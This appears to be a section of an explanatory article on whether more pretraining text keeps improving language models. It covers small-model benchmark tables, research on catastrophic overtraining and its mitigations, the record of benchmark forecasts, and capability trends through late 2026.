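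The two DeepSeek-V4 models were trained on almost the same number of tokens, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of size. After further training to answer questions and reason, Flash scores lower than the much larger Pro on knowledge tests, but gets comparable results on reasoning tests when it can generate a longer chain of reasoning before answering. This fits the estimate that a model can store only about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, since extra reasoning can't recover a fact that the model never stored.

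After pretraining, DeepSeek fine-tunes separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding. It then improves them by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and trains a single model to imitate them all. The released models' scores therefore depend on this further training as well as on pretraining with 33 trillion tokens of text.

#### Small models trained on trillions of tokens

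Small models are closer to the forecast's RoBERTa-base, which has only 125 million parameters. Alibaba tested base models from two generations of Qwen alongside Google's Gemma 3. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer choices instead of four.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens seen | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 2 trillion | 26.3 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 18 trillion | 47.5 | 15.7 |
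| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 52.8 | 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | 60.9 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 62.6 | 36.8 |

A model with 0.6 billion parameters can evidently learn a great deal from a large corpus. In the larger pair of Qwen models, though, doubling the tokens added less than 2 points on MMLU and more than 8 on MMLU-Pro, so the size of the gain depends on the test. The newer corpus also contains more science, code and model-written textbooks, which resemble exam questions more closely than ordinary web pages do. Gemma's score is close to what guessing would give, possibly because the model had not yet learned to match answers with letters, a skill the OLMo 2 models acquired suddenly.

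Comparing saved copies from a single training run avoids most of these differences. SmolLM2's scores after instruction tuning kept rising with pretraining, but it is only a partial example because its developers at Hugging Face changed the text mixture several times during its 11 trillion tokens. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested saved copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. As pretraining continued to 3 trillion tokens, 75 times the size of RoBERTa's corpus, the base model kept improving on every test they used, including science questions, everyday physics and choosing sensible endings for short scenes.

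### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

The forecast concerned fine-tuned models, and the OLMo-1B results look different after fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues trained each saved copy to follow instructions, using a set of conversations from Anthropic and the learning rate that worked best for that copy. The copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% worse on the ARC science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of a copy pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

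Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They averaged three fine-tuning runs for each copy, so one unlucky run does not explain the decline. Under the same conditions, 7-billion-parameter OLMo models showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but they had been trained on only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller model.

#### Sensitivity to small changes

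Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, which can damage abilities learned in pretraining. Springer and colleagues propose that the same amount of change does more damage the longer a model has been pretrained, which they call progressive sensitivity. They tested this by training models with 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, then adding random noise to the parameters. The noise raised perplexity more in models pretrained for longer. With enough noise, perplexity fell and then rose as pretraining grew longer.

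Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, express the damage with an approximation:

increase in pretraining loss ≈ ½ · ‖Δ‖² · κ

Here ‖Δ‖ is the distance that fine-tuning moves the parameters, and κ is the curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises in that direction. Two models can have the same loss and very different curvature. The one with the higher curvature loses more of its earlier abilities when fine-tuning moves both the same distance.

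Springer and colleagues also analysed a simple two-layer network that learns patterns one at a time, from strongest to weakest. If they add noise of size γ to its parameters after training, learning one more pattern of strength σ changes the noisy network's loss by at least

(2dγ² − σ) · σ

where d is the number of inputs. For a strong pattern the expression is negative, so learning it can still lower the loss. Once σ is smaller than 2dγ², each further pattern raises the loss, because the noise does more harm than the pattern does good. If language models learn in a similar order, the latest tokens teach the weakest patterns and have the worst balance of benefit and risk.

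In one fine-tuning experiment, after very long pretraining, a 30-million-parameter model did worse on RTE, one of the forecast's five tasks, even though the researchers had tuned the learning rate. In the experiments on film-review opinions and on mathematics and code, the tuned models got worse at predicting general text after long pretraining, but not at the new task.

These were all generative models, and encoders may behave differently. The smaller UltraBERT encoder was trained on almost 60,000 tokens per parameter, and its fine-tuned scores levelled off without an obvious fall.

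#### Replies in 2026

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) argues that the learning rate schedule is a main cause. Developers lower the rate towards the end of pretraining because this reduces the loss. In two models whose developers had kept the rate constant for most of the run, sensitivity to noise stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose sharply. In one of them, SmolLM3, the damage from fine-tuning rose at the same point. The paper does not claim to have proved the cause, because its evidence is that these changes coincided in existing models.

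Learning-rate decay probably isn't the whole explanation. In their small-scale experiments, Springer and colleagues decayed the learning rate to zero in every model, and the models trained longer were still more sensitive. Their OLMo-1B comparison is less clear because its checkpoints come from different points on a single learning-rate decay schedule.

In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the schedule by training models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, some with a falling learning rate and others with a constant one. The table compares the results for the constant rate with the best result from any falling schedule.

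| Parameters | Pretraining loss | Base model's scores | Scores after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.071 nats worse | 1.7 points lower | 0.3 points higher |
| 8 billion | 0.127 nats worse | 0.8 points lower | 1.1 points higher |

The same pattern appeared in a test with 2 trillion tokens. The gains after fine-tuning were small, but the larger model achieved them even though its pretraining loss was higher by more than half of the reduction that ten times more text would bring a model the size of RoBERTa-base. A forecast that converts loss into fine-tuned scores therefore has to assume a particular learning-rate schedule.

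Watts and colleagues tried to reduce the curvature. Their method calculates each training update after shifting the parameters slightly in a direction that raises the loss, so the model settles where small parameter changes affect the loss less. In a model with 60 million parameters trained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.1 nats instead of 0.5. The advantage grew with the number of pretraining tokens. The method roughly doubles the compute needed for each step, but using it only near the end of pretraining also helped. On a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained on 4 trillion tokens, it reduced the decline in earlier abilities after fine-tuning on mathematics by 31%.

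A simpler option is stronger weight decay, which also lets models learn more from repeated text. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that models pretrained with stronger weight decay perform better after fine-tuning, across a range of fine-tuning settings. Together, these results suggest that developers can avoid or delay much of the harm from long pretraining, but the usual recipe for minimising the pretraining loss does not do so.

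### The record of benchmark forecasts

Like the New York University group in the same year, Finnveden (2020) extrapolated model performance. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* used the GPT-3 paper's results for eight models of different sizes, rescaled each benchmark so that guessing counted as zero, and compared the scores with the models' prediction loss. Most benchmarks improved smoothly as the loss fell, though arithmetic was an exception. OpenAI had trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, so the trend reflects model size alone. The New York University curves have nearly the opposite design, since most of their models are the same size.

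Finnveden judged that reaching scores near the maximum would take at least about 1,000 times as much computation as GPT-3. A follow-up post, *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, adds Google's PaLM to the graph, and a third post adds GPT-4. The table shows how scores on two of the GPT-3 paper's benchmarks changed, using the companies' published results. OpenAI has not disclosed how much computation went into GPT-4, so the figure for it is based on an estimate by Epoch AI.

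| Model | Computation compared with GPT-3 | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1 | 79.3% | 51.5% |
| PaLM | 8 times | 83.8% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4 | about 70 times | 95.3% | 96.3% |

PaLM was well short of the maximum, as Finnveden expected. GPT-4 came close to it on both tests with less than a tenth of the projected computation. The companies used different numbers of solved examples in the prompts, but that can't account for a gain of 30 points on ARC-Challenge between PaLM and GPT-4. The gain probably came in part from a method that Hoffmann and colleagues described in 2022, which gets a lower loss from the same computation by training on more text. Better data, further training after pretraining and leaked test questions may also have contributed. A change in training methods can therefore make a forecast based on computation too pessimistic, even if the relationship between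 loss and scores stays the same.

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested such forecasts more systematically. It covers 36 models from 11 designs, spanning a 100,000-fold range of computation. Overall scores followed an S-shaped curve fairly smoothly. In the 2024 version of the paper, its author, David Owen, reported that predictions reaching ten times beyond the computation in the fit had an average error of 6 percentage points for the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks.

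An error of 18 points is more than three times the gap between RoBERTa and people on SuperGLUE. OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4 were more accurate, but the company controlled the training recipe and chose what to predict. Owen's method also treats a larger model and more text as interchangeable if they use the same computation, so even an accurate forecast from it would not show how much text alone contributes.

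### Capability in late 2026

Developers have continued to improve their models while the largest published corpora have stayed below about 40 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index tracks this improvement by combining many benchmarks, so it remains useful when models reach the top of any one of them. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it later that month. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The index measures finished models, and neither company publishes its corpus size, so the effect of training text on the scores can't be separated from the effect of other changes.

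Leading researchers have disagreed about how much pretraining can still add. In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a machine-learning conference that pretraining in its familiar form would end, because computing power keeps growing while the supply of internet text is limited. In November 2025, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind attributed Gemini 3's large improvement partly to better pretraining and said he saw no limit ahead. Both could be right if Gemini 3's gains came from making better use of the available text.

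Moonshot AI's latest model is an example of that kind of gain. *Kimi K3* (2026) announces a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Kimi K2. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, cites the company's claim that K3 has about 2.5 times better "overall scaling efficiency". If this means K3 needs 2.5 times less computation for the same result, the improvement comes from its design and training methods and would not require a larger corpus.
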